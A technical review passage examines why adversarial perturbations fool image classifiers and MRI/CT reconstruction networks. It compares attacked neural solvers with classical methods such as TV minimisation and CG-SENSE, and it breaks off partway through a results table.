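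A discontinuity also does not by itself put a boundary close to any particular image. Let g(x) be the correct label's score minus that of the highest-scoring other label, and suppose that no perturbation can change this lead by more than L times the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. The boundary is then at least g(x)/L away. With a lead of 5 and L = 10, the distance is at least 0.5, the usual ℓ2 perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. With L = 1000, the guaranteed distance is only 0.005. Classifiers are easy to fool because their scores change rapidly with the input compared with the size of their leads, and a solver's output can also change rapidly with its input.

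Classification, like reconstruction, can be both stable and accurate, since people still recognise most of the images that fool a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a sufficiently large network can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but that ordinary training does not require the network to learn one. Training a reconstruction network to minimise its average error doesn't require stability either, so it may well produce an unstable method if that method has a slightly lower error on the training images.

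Reconstruction has one advantage over classification because engineers usually know the forward operator and can build it into the network, as unrolled designs do. Classification has no comparable formula relating a class such as "cat" to the pixels of an image.

### How tiny changes add up

The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't depend on a boundary. Consider a linear score, Σwᵢxᵢ, with one weight for each of n pixels. An FGSM perturbation, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, changes the score by

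ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of the weights. Adding more pixels of the same kind increases this number, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a perturbation changes each of them by 0.01, so its ℓ2 norm is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the changes match those of the weights, each pixel contributes 0.0001 and the score moves by 1. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The two perturbations look equally faint, but the matched one typically has about a hundred times the effect. For an image of only 100 pixels, with weights and changes of the same size, the effects would be 0.01 and about 0.001, a ratio of about ten.

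Linear models do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, FGSM finds exactly the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks share linear models' vulnerability to adversarial examples because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. For comparison, the paper also reports an attack on a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only near certain reference images. This network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, whereas the deep network was almost certain of its errors.

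Reconstruction networks largely consist of the same nearly linear units. For a small perturbation e of the measurements,

Rec(y + e) ≈ Rec(y) + Je,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output pixel with respect to each measurement. Every row of J acts like the weights of a linear score, so tiny changes in the measurements can add up in any output pixel. The accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues describe therefore applies to solvers as well. How much harm it does depends on what happens across the whole image.

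### One score or ten thousand pixels

Suppose a solver has an amplification of 1, and the perturbation again has an ℓ2 norm of 1, changing each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01. The output may then change by 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels, which nobody would see. But it may instead change by 0.2 in each of 25 pixels, because √(25 × 0.2²) is also 1. A 5 × 5 patch brightened by a fifth of the range from black to white would be clearly visible.

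The ℓ2 error is the same in both cases. If the true image's pixels have a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, the image has a norm of 50 and the relative error is 2%. So a solver can be stable by this measure and still turn a hard-to-detect change in the data into a visible local artefact.

Even an exact inverse Fourier transform can turn many small changes in the data into a large change in one pixel. With the usual scaling, the transform preserves the ℓ2 norm, so its amplification is 1 for every perturbation. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 points in k-space changes just one pixel of the image, by 10,000 × 0.01/√10,000 = 1, which takes it from black to white. The transform is working correctly, since a scanner would record the same altered data from an image with one extra bright pixel, and a solver that suppressed the pixel would have to ignore the measurements.

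The same example shows why it is harder to damage a whole image than a classifier's score. The perturbation lines up perfectly with the weights of one output pixel and has no effect on the other 9,999. Changing one number by 1 may change a classifier's label. To ruin an entire reconstruction, an attacker needs a direction in which many output pixels respond strongly at once, and such a direction may not exist for a given solver.

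### Why random noise is milder even for a linear solver

For a linear solver, we can tell whether such a direction exists from the singular values. We can split the solver's input space into perpendicular directions. The solver maps each one to an output direction and scales it by a fixed number, called its singular value. The output directions are also perpendicular, so the largest singular value is the most the solver can amplify any input.

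Take a linear solver with 100 singular values, of which 99 are 1 and one is 10. Random noise with a norm of 1 has, on average, a hundredth of its squared length in each direction. The average squared norm of the output change is

(99 × 1² + 1 × 10²)/100 = 1.99,

so the solver amplifies random noise by a factor of about √1.99, or 1.4. Worst-case noise lies entirely in the one bad direction, and the solver amplifies it by a factor of 10. It does about seven times as much damage as random noise of the same size, even though this solver involves no neural network, no training and no decision boundary.

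Genzel and colleagues found that the gap between the effects of random and worst-case noise was similar for TV minimisation and for their neural networks. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove a defect specific to neural networks. Showing that a network is unusually unstable requires comparing it with another solver under an equally strong attack.

The size of the gap depends on how unequal the singular values σᵢ are. For n input directions, the ratio of worst-case to typical random amplification is

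σ_max / √(Σσᵢ²/n).

A linear score responds only to the direction of its weight vector. All its other singular values are zero, so the ratio is √n whatever the weights, or 100 for the 10,000 pixels in the first example. A solver that treats all directions equally, such as the inverse Fourier transform, has a ratio of 1, so random noise causes as large an ℓ2 error as any other noise of the same size. Many solvers lie in between. Accumulation in high dimensions therefore guarantees a large gap for a linear classifier but not for a solver.

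Random noise can therefore be more useful for training solvers than classifiers, though it may still miss a rare bad direction. Training with it barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST classifier, because the noise rarely lined up with the most harmful direction. In the solver with 100 singular values, the single bad direction causes about half (100/199) of the expected squared error from random noise, so training on noisy measurements would penalise that direction heavily. With 9,999 singular values of 1 and one of 10, the bad direction would cause only about 1% of the error.

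### Predictive but fragile features

The linear explanation shows how an attacker can exploit a classifier's weights, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these weights help the classifier label images correctly. Natural images contain faint patterns that predict the label well, and the network learns to use them during training even though people can't see them.

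In their definition, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels c = +1 and c = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

E[c · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the correlation is still there after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over δ of c · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ ≥ 0.

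A fragile feature (they call it non-robust) is useful but fails the second test, because a permitted perturbation can reverse the correlation.

The earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds: the large feature is robust, and the faint shifts in the pixels are fragile. Training for accuracy can give a fragile feature an enormous weight. If features vary independently and normally, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose x₁ averages ±1 in the two classes with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ averages ±0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The classifier then uses the sign of x₁ + 400x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts x₂ by only 0.02 in the wrong direction cuts this to 9%. (The numbers here are unscaled, to show how small the shift is.)

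Ilyas and colleagues analysed this situation for normally distributed classes in any number of dimensions. They proved that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's ℓ2 norm, which treats all directions alike, and the distance the classifier learns from the data, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. For a given total variance, the extra loss from an attack is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

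In their main experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) tested whether fragile features are useful for classifying real photographs. They took CIFAR-10 images, chose a wrong class for each one, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class. They then relabelled each image with its wrong class, so a picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

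A network trained on meaningless labels would have been right about 10% of the time. With randomly chosen wrong classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. The images might still have contained a slight visible hint of the new class, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A network relying on the visible features would then have consistently given the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify normal photographs.

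They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than one trained on the original photographs, so the choice of data can cause or reduce vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

This does not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features and do not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations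 of images from them alone, not just how to assign labels.

### When would a solver use a fragile feature?

If the measurements determine the image and the noise is small, relying on fragile features would add little to a solver's accuracy, because the inverse of the forward operator already gives an accurate answer. How much that inverse amplifies measurement errors depends on the physics of the scanner (the factor is 1 for fully sampled MRI) rather than on patterns in the training images.

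When measurements are missing, however, the most accurate solver can amplify small errors. Suppose the scanner measures the strength a of a faint pattern but not the strength b of a strong one. Across the training images, a has a standard deviation of 0.01 and b has a standard deviation of 1. If b equals 100a in every training image, the most accurate solver estimates b by multiplying the measured a by 100, so an error of 0.01 in a changes the reconstruction by 1. The faint pattern is then a fragile feature in much the same sense as x₂ above, except that it predicts part of an image instead of a label.

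Noise in the measurements reduces the incentive to use it. If the recorded value contains independent noise with a standard deviation s, the linear rule with the smallest average squared error multiplies it by

100 × 0.01²/(0.01² + s²).

The multiplier is 50 for s = 0.01 and about 1 for s = 0.1. Training on noise-free data does not encourage a network to make this correction.

So fragile features can carry over to reconstruction, but mainly where the solver has to infer missing data. Ilyas and colleagues tested only classifiers, and the example assumes a perfect correlation, which is unlikely in real scans. Experiments would be needed to measure how strongly faint recorded patterns predict missing ones in knee or brain scans.

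Solvers may also have blind spots like the adversarial bugs in classifiers. One way to distinguish these from fragile features that networks share is to test whether perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the systematically mislabelled images. Transferred perturbations most often fooled the types that learned most from these images, which fits the idea that different networks learn the same fragile features. A blind spot in one network's weights should not affect another network in this way.

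### Do crowded representations make solvers vulnerable?

An explanation that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 concerns the way networks store information. A layer with 500 units can represent more than 500 features if it assigns each one a direction and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a network that reads out feature j gets

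aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, an attacker who increases each of them by 0.02 raises the readout of feature j by 0.2 without changing feature j itself. Small changes again add up, and superposition gives a reason for the form of the weights.

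In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this with an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct label after any perturbation. The input contained evidence for k classes, the label was the class with the most evidence, and the network had to pass this evidence through a layer of m units. When m was smaller than k, a formula based on the overlaps predicted the attacks closely. With 90 classes and 30 units, the predicted perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with those found by PGD, where 1 means the same direction, compared with zero for random directions. When m equalled k, the network could keep the classes separate, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

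Overlaps also explained why attacks transferred between networks in this task. Only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the training data did not determine how features were arranged, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced different networks into almost the same arrangement.

Interference explained only part of the vulnerability in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With two units in that layer, the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

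Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy model that comes closer to an inverse problem. It compresses 100 features into 20 units through h = Wx, and then reconstructs them with

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. The attack adds a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm equal to 10% of the average input norm, and tries to make that error as large as possible.

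They trained 30 such models on data with different levels of sparsity. Models that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, except at one sparsity level, where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the models more robust and also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. These models have no classes or labels, so a decision boundary can't be the cause of their vulnerability.

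MRI reconstruction is fairly similar to the toy model. The zero-filled image is AᵀAx, and the toy model likewise computes WᵀWx before it applies the bias and ReLU. Undersampling makes the contributions of different pixels overlap in the data, so the zero-filled image has artefacts where one part of the picture leaks into another. A reconstruction network has to separate these contributions.

But reconstruction differs from the toy model in two important ways. First, adversarial training can change W in the toy model, whereas the scanner and the sampling pattern determine A, so training a reconstruction network can't reduce the overlap in the data. Second, the toy model reconstructs with a single layer, and better solvers can handle a great deal of overlap, so interference makes a simple solver vulnerable but not necessarily every solver. Where its assumptions hold, the stability bound of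 Candes, Romberg and Tao covers even deliberately chosen measurement noise. Gorton and Lewis are therefore incorrect about measurement noise when they say that compressed sensing guarantees reconstruction only under random conditions, not adversarial ones.

The toy attack also changes the signal itself, whereas an attack on a scanner would change the measurements. A perturbation that slightly activates many features makes the signal less sparse, which weakens the compressed-sensing bound. So the experiment shows that reconstruction can have this weakness, but not how vulnerable a full-size reconstruction network is to noise in its measurements.

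### Explanations based on geometry and slow learning

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers an explanation that depends much more on classes. For each class, it considers the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on how the number is estimated. If the "cat" set varies in almost every dimension, any picture of a dog must be very close to it.

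They supported this with a calculation that models the set as an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072. They also compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that were further from other images. However, they sampled each set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise, so a high estimated dimension is partly another measure of how easily the network is fooled.

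A solver outputs no class or confidence, so this explanation has no direct counterpart in reconstruction. One could consider all the measurements from which a solver produces an image with a visible tumour, but this requires a yes-or-no decision about whether a tumour is visible, which in effect makes the solver part of a classifier.

By contrast, slow learning could affect both tasks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note that gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the training images hardly vary. They argue that this makes a classifier vulnerable if the main directions of variation are not enough to separate the classes. In their experiments, robustness improved greatly with much longer training and with optimisation methods that correct for the slow directions.

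The slow learning does not depend on class labels. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear solver on squared error with a step size of 0.5. In a direction where the measurements have variance 1, the error in the solver's weights halves at every step. Where the variance is 0.0001, each step removes only 0.005% of the error, leaving about 61% after 10,000 steps. The average loss barely reflects this remaining error because the training data vary little in that direction, but worst-case noise can push the measurements that way immediately. Whether this matters for full-size reconstruction networks would depend on how large the remaining error in the weights is, and the experiments by Haldar and colleagues concern classification.

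### When does a changed output count as a failure?

The image from even a stable solver may go to a person or program that makes a yes-or-no decision. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed handwritten digits of 784 pixels from 300 random measurements, passed the results to a neural network that identified the digit, and searched for noise that would change the identification. Accuracy was almost perfect for small amounts of noise but fell to zero as the noise increased, even though the reconstructed digit in their example remained recognisable to people. The same happened with TV minimisation as the solver. The decision boundary in this setup is in the classifier, so making the solver robust does not remove it.

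In other cases it is unclear whether the solver has failed. When Genzel and colleagues attacked networks trained on images of ellipses, the largest perturbations added false ellipses to the reconstruction. Similar ellipses appeared when they applied TV minimisation to the same altered measurements. In their CT test, the artefacts were already visible in the filtered back projection, before the network had processed it. TV minimisation and filtered back projection do not learn from training images, so a fragile feature learned by the network can't be the only cause. Genzel and colleagues conclude that the networks were responding to actual features of the corrupted data, much as the inverse Fourier transform does in the bright-pixel example.

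Their test is good evidence that the perturbation contained the ellipses, though the network may still have made them stronger than the data justified. Perturbations computed for TV minimisation did not transfer to the networks, so the two kinds of solver do not share all their weaknesses. A false ellipse misleads a radiologist whether it came from the data or the network. The attack formula also counts it as an error in both cases, because it compares the output with the true image.

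The decision boundary therefore changes what counts as a failure more than it explains why failures occur. Accumulation applies to every solver, but the damage depends on the singular values. Fragile features, interference and slow learning can all make some of those values large, although the evidence for them comes from classifiers and toy models. Only the explanation based on confident class regions does not apply to a solver on its own. Continuous output doesn't rule out instability in a reconstruction network, but none of these mechanisms makes it inevitable.

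## Do reconstruction networks fail more easily than classical solvers under attack?

When researchers attack both kinds of solver, reconstruction networks do not consistently fail more easily than classical ones. The belief that they do comes mainly from experiments that attacked only the networks. Classical solvers also fail under perturbations computed for them, and which kind does worse depends on the images, the size of the attack and how the networks were trained.

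### Early attacks on networks alone

Genzel and colleagues believe Huang and colleagues (2018) were the first to attack a reconstruction network. The network was for limited-angle CT, in which the scanner views the body from only part of the full range of angles. Distorting its input could make small features disappear from the reconstruction. Genzel and colleagues point out that no method can reliably recover certain parts of an image from a limited range of angles, so the missing views, rather than the network, may have caused the loss. The distortion also did not correspond to noise in the measurements.

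Antun and colleagues ran a much broader test on six existing networks with different designs, training images and amounts of data. They searched for tiny harmful perturbations, added small but clearly visible details to the image (card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT"), and gave the networks more measurements than they had in training. A dash in the table means the main article describes no result.

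| Network | Task and data | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, one coil, 60% of k-space | Severe damage | Preserved | Design does not allow it |
| DAGAN | MRI, one coil, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse images |
| Deep MRI | MRI, one coil, 33% | Severe damage | Preserved | Better images |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15 coils, 15% | Misleading artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
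| Med 50 | CT, 50 views, trained on medical scans | Moderately unstable | – | Worse images |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views, trained on ellipses | – | Lost completely | Much worse images |

To find a tiny perturbation r of the image x, Antun and colleagues looked for a large value of

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖₂² − (λ/2)‖r‖₂²,

where f is the network. The first term rewards a change in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large perturbations. The weight λ takes the place of a fixed perturbation budget. Darestani and colleagues later found it difficult to choose λ so that the perturbation had a particular size, which makes this attack awkward for comparing solvers at equal noise levels.

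Antun and colleagues attacked Deep MRI with three almost invisible perturbations of increasing size, which they got by stopping the search at different points. The largest turned a heart scan into an image that any clinician would reject. The smallest may be more dangerous, because it produced an artefact that could pass for real anatomy. To test AUTOMAP, they added a small heart symbol to a brain scan, and it disappeared from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew. The damaged image only looked noisy, as many MRI scans do, so a radiologist would have little reason to distrust it.

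Antun and colleagues also argue that such failures are not necessarily rare. When they added random noise a quarter as large as the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, the artefact remained. They infer that a region of harmful perturbations surrounds the one they found, so there is some chance of encountering one in practice.

This evidence is weak. As in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, random noise usually has only a small component in the harmful direction, so adding some leaves the perturbation almost intact. Noise alone would typically need to be about 100 times as large as the perturbation to do the same damage. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is hard to estimate and suggest that a moving patient or faulty equipment could produce the harmful part.

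The other two tests concern different weaknesses. AUTOMAP and Deep MRI, for example, preserved the added symbols but were very sensitive to tiny perturbations. Ell 50's failure to reproduce letters is unsurprising because its training images contained only ellipses. The test with more measurements matters because some scanners let the operator choose how much data to collect for each scan. If extra data don't improve the image, a hospital may need a separate network for every setting.

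The results are images, apart from plots of PSNR against the amount of data. They show what kinds of artefact can occur, but not how fast the error grows with the noise.

### Why every solver needs its own attack

Antun and colleagues also reconstructed the perturbed data with classical solvers based on compressed sensing, and the resulting images showed no comparable damage. They used this as a check that the instability came from the network and not from the inverse problem itself. But they computed the perturbations to harm the networks, and did not search for ones that would harm the classical solvers.

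Two linear solvers can have the same worst-case amplification and still respond differently to the same noise. Suppose one solver multiplies the first of two measurements by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, while another solver does the reverse. Both amplify noise by at most a factor of 10. Noise of (0.1, 0) changes the first solver's output by 1 and the second's by only 0.1. Testing only that noise would make the second solver look ten times as stable, but noise of (0, 0.1) gives the opposite result.

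A fair comparison therefore has to attack each solver separately, as Genzel and colleagues and Darestani and colleagues both insist. The check by Antun and colleagues still shows that the data did not make the artefact unavoidable, since another solver produced a good image from the same data. It does not show that the classical solver is more stable overall.

### Attacking total-variation minimisation

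In a study released as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2023, Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and compared them with TV minimisation, attacking every solver. They used inverse problems of increasing realism. The simplest was to recover piecewise constant one-dimensional signals of 256 values from 100 random Gaussian measurements. The others used the handwritten digits described earlier, images of ellipses with Fourier or CT measurements, and fastMRI knee scans of 320 × 320 pixels, for which the mask kept about 17% of k-space.

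Most of the networks belonged to five types. The first used a U-Net to clean up a crude reconstruction, and the second replaced the U-Net with Tiramisu, a more densely connected relative. Two further versions also learned the crude reconstruction step. The fifth, ItNet, alternates eight times between a U-Net and a step that moves the image towards agreement with the measurements. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the training data of all the networks in the main comparison.

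Automatic differentiation supplies the gradient needed to attack the networks. TV minimisation is harder to attack this way because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem rather than the result of a fixed formula. Genzel and colleagues solved that problem with ADMM, an iterative algorithm that repeats a few simple operations until the image barely changes. They unrolled these repetitions into a long chain of calculations so that automatic differentiation could compute how the final image depends on each measurement. A full chain takes too much memory and accumulates numerical errors, so they started close to the solution and unrolled fewer repetitions.

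The attack limited the ℓ2 norm of the noise to a percentage of the norm of the clean measurements. The search started from several random perturbations and kept the one that did the most damage. The table gives the average relative ℓ2 error over 50 test signals or images, or 30 for the knee images.

| Images | Worst-case noise | TV minimisation | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D signals | none | 0.00% | 2.53% | 0.45% |
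| | 1% | 3.36% | 4.49% | 1.80% |
| | 6% | 17.21% | 18.27% | 16.42% |
| Digits | none | 15.32% | 9.79% | 2.47% |
| | 1% | 20.50% | 10.71% | 3.53% |
| | 10% | 50.85% | 25.08% | 18.06% |
| Ellipses (Fourier) | none | 0.44% | 2.94% | 1.45% |
| | 1% | 4.34% | 5.70% | 4.21% |
| | 8% | 20.72% | 20.41% | 18.98% |
| Knees | none | 8.39% | 8.18% | 7.08% |
| | 1% | 10.34% | 8.67% | 7.67% |
| | 2.5% | 12.96% | 9.84% | 9.20% |

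Genzel and colleagues conclude that in every set-up some networks were at least as robust as TV minimisation. The figures support this for ItNet at all but the lowest noise levels. On the ellipses, TV minimisation had a lower error than all five networks at 0.5% noise, and than all but ItNet at every level from 1% to 5%.

The results depend heavily on how well the images suit TV minimisation, which assumes they are piecewise constant. The 1D signals are exactly piecewise constant and the ellipses nearly so, and on these the networks and TV minimisation perform similarly. The digits and knees fit the assumption less well, and on these TV minimisation is less accurate than the networks even without noise. The digits are an especially poor test because the set-up treats each image as one long row of pixels, so TV minimisation leaves horizontal streaks.

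### Total error and added error

The errors in the table include both the mistakes a solver makes on clean data and the change that the noise causes. On the ellipses, 1% noise raises the error of TV minimisation by 3.9 percentage points, from 0.44% to 4.34%, and the U-Net's error by 2.8 points. The U-Net therefore seems more stable, although its total error is higher.

But if the change caused by the noise is at right angles to the existing error, the squares of the two add. The change would then be about √(5.70² − 2.94²) = 4.9% for the U-Net and √(4.34² − 0.44²) = 4.3% for TV minimisation, which reverses the order. We can't tell from the average errors alone which calculation is closer to the truth, so it is unclear from the ellipses which of these two solvers amplifies noise more.

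The result is clearer for the knee scans. At 2.5% noise, the same two calculations give a change of 4.6% or 9.9% for TV minimisation and 1.7% or 5.5% for the U-Net, so the U-Net is more stable by either one. This test is also the most realistic, though it simulates a single-coil scanner.

On the ellipses at a noise level of 8%, random noise gives an error of 5.5% for TV minimisation and 2.5% for ItNet. Worst-case noise raises these errors by similar amounts, about 15 points for TV minimisation and 16 for ItNet, but the ratio of worst-case to random error is twice as large for ItNet (7.6 against 3.8). Because ItNet handles random noise so well, testing it with random noise alone would give a misleading idea of its worst case.

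The ranking can also depend on how damage is measured. On the ellipses at 8% noise, ItNet has the lower ℓ2 error, but TV minimisation has the better SSIM, 0.93 against 0.88. Genzel and colleagues explain that the attack on TV minimisation produces isolated bright or dark points, which seem to affect SSIM less than PSNR. At lower noise levels, TV minimisation turned smooth slopes into steps and lost resolution, while the networks' images stayed sharp.

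### Did the false ellipses come from the data?

In the transfer test described earlier, TV minimisation reproduced ItNet's false ellipses from the same perturbed data. This suggests that the perturbation itself resembles the measurements of an ellipse, so any solver that fits the data closely should show one. If a quirk of ItNet's weights were responsible, TV minimisation, which has no trained weights, should not have produced the same shapes.

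Suppose v is an image that contains only a faint ellipse, and an attacker chooses the noise e = Av. The altered measurements are then

y + e = Ax + Av = A(x + v),

which is exactly what the scanner would record if the ellipse were real. As with the extra bright pixel in the earlier Fourier example, reproducing the ellipse is then the correct response to the data.

Still, much of ItNet's error must come from how the network processes the perturbation, for instance when it fills in the skipped frequencies to complete an ellipse. In the Fourier set-up, perturbing the measurements changes the recorded frequencies of the image by the same amount. At 8% noise, this change is at most 8% of the image's norm, but ItNet's error was about 19%. TV minimisation also amplified the noise, with an error of 20.7% under its own attack.

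Perturbations designed against TV minimisation fail to transfer to the networks, which is consistent with attacks damaging the two methods in different ways. A perturbation that makes TV minimisation produce isolated points exploits a weakness specific to that method, because a network trained on ellipses has learned that such points are unlikely.

Other experiments gave mixed results on whether perturbations transfer between networks and classical solvers. The perturbations that Antun and colleagues computed for networks hardly affected classical solvers, so in their case the data did not contain a convincing false feature. Auras and colleagues, however, cite work in which perturbations computed for classical solvers transferred well to networks. Whether the two kinds of solver share weaknesses therefore seems to depend on the particular solvers and the attack.

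### Four solvers and four attacks

Darestani and colleagues carried out the most systematic transfer test, on 15-coil knee scans with a quarter of the usual data. They compared a U-Net, a leading unrolled network called VarNet, wavelet-sparsity minimisation and ConvDecoder. ConvDecoder is a neural network that starts with random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of a single scan. It does not learn from example images, so it relies on its structure to favour realistic ones.

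Instead of writing out the steps of the classical algorithm, they searched for the noise and the damaged image together. For wavelet sparsity, they minimised

½‖Ax̂ − (Ax + e)‖₂² + λ‖Hx̂‖₁ − β‖x̂ − x‖₂²

over both the reconstruction x̂ and the noise e, within a fixed budget for e. The first two terms are the solver's own objective, so they favour images that the solver might return. The last term rewards distance from the true image. Afterwards they discarded x̂ and ran the ordinary solver on the perturbed data, to make sure that the damage was real.

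For each of ten images, they computed a perturbation for each solver and applied it to all four. The noise went up to 8% of the norm of the k-space data. Each solver was vulnerable to the perturbation computed for it. Perturbations computed for the U-Net had a relatively mild effect on wavelet sparsity, and vice versa. The attack on wavelet sparsity worked about as well when they replaced wavelets with two other common image representations.

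This explains how Antun and colleagues could find that their perturbations did not harm classical solvers. Darestani and colleagues would have seen the same pattern if they had tested only the perturbations made for the U-Net, but the U-Net would have looked like the robust method if they had tested only those made for wavelet sparsity.

In the measured results, ConvDecoder did slightly best under its own attack, followed by the U-Net and wavelet sparsity, with VarNet slightly behind. The paper's warning against strict rankings applies here, because the search for the attack is non-convex and may have come close to the worst case for one solver and not for another.

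They also tested for failures that need no attacker. When they trained or tuned the solvers on fastMRI knee scans and tested them on scans from another collection, image quality fell by a similar amount for all four. The same happened when they switched between knees and brains. Classical solvers also depend somewhat on data, because settings such as λ have to be tuned on particular images. Despite the similar drops in quality, the two trained networks left visible artefacts in some images after a switch of anatomy, while ConvDecoder was more stable.

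To test how well each method recovers small details, they measured the error only in regions of 22 knee scans where experts had marked real abnormalities. VarNet did best, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and wavelet sparsity, the same order as for overall image quality. This is evidence against the idea that networks gain accuracy by sacrificing small features, although 22 scans from a single collection can't show whether the result holds for rare diseases.

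### Conventional MRI methods can fail too

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked methods that do not use neural networks at all. Their main target, CG-SENSE, looks for the image that best fits the data from all the coils. If E is the forward operator including the sensitivity of each coil, the solution is

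x = (EᴴE)⁻¹Eᴴy,

where Eᴴ turns the measurements into a zero-filled image. The formula contains no assumption about what images look like. It is unstable if the coils hardly register some pattern, because the inverse then has to amplify that pattern strongly.

The experiment used 15-coil knee scans with a quarter of the usual data and a single FGSM step that changed no pixel of the zero-filled image by more than 1/255 of the brightest value. CG-SENSE failed visibly. The same perturbation, though not designed for them, also caused failures in a multi-coil compressed-sensing solver and in GRAPPA, which estimates missing points in k-space from their recorded neighbours. The results are example images rather than average errors, so they show that these methods can fail but not how they compare with networks.

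Perturbing the zero-filled image also makes the methods look less stable to measurement noise than they are. Suppose a pattern of size 1 in the image produces measurements of size 0.1. Eᴴ shrinks it by another factor of ten, so its size in the zero-filled image is 0.01, and CG-SENSE must multiply it by 100 to restore it. A perturbation of 0.01 in the zero-filled image therefore changes the output by 1, but it corresponds to a perturbation of at least 0.1 in the measurements. CG-SENSE thus amplifies measurement noise by a factor of 10, which is still a serious instability but less extreme than the factor of 100 seen in the attack.

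Zhang and colleagues also attacked an unrolled network, which alternates between a trained image-cleaning part and a step that enforces agreement with the data. The attack made the complete network fail. Passing the perturbed input through a single cleaning part had little effect, but passing it through a single data step visibly degraded the image. They conclude that the attack mainly exploits the data steps, which contain the known physics of the scanner and no neural network.

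This appears to conflict with Genzel and colleagues' result that steps towards agreement with the data can make networks more robust. The difference is probably due to the forward operator. In Genzel and colleagues' single-coil set-up, each recorded frequency enters the data at full strength, and ItNet takes only a small step to reduce the mismatch. The network that Zhang and colleagues attacked inverts a matrix that depends on many coils and may amplify some patterns strongly. Building the physics into a network therefore helps only to the extent that the physics and the way the network uses it are stable.

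### A test in which TV minimisation did better

Auras and colleagues attacked several solvers in a test modelled on Genzel and colleagues' 1D experiment, with signals of 1,024 values and 512 measurements. The attack could change each measurement by up to 0.2. This time TV minimisation was clearly more stable than the networks.

| Solver | Squared error before attack | Squared error after attack | Amplification |
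|---|---|---|---|
| TV minimisation | 0.66 | 11.54 | 0.67 |
| U-Net | 0.38 | 25.51 | 1.04 |
| ItNet | 0.34 | 23.57 | 1.01 |
| Tiramisu | 8.68 | 46.97 | 1.12 |
| Tikhonov, weak smoothing | 4.39 | 86.37 | 1.81 |
| Tikhonov, strong smoothing | 30.85 | 51.45 | 0.56 |

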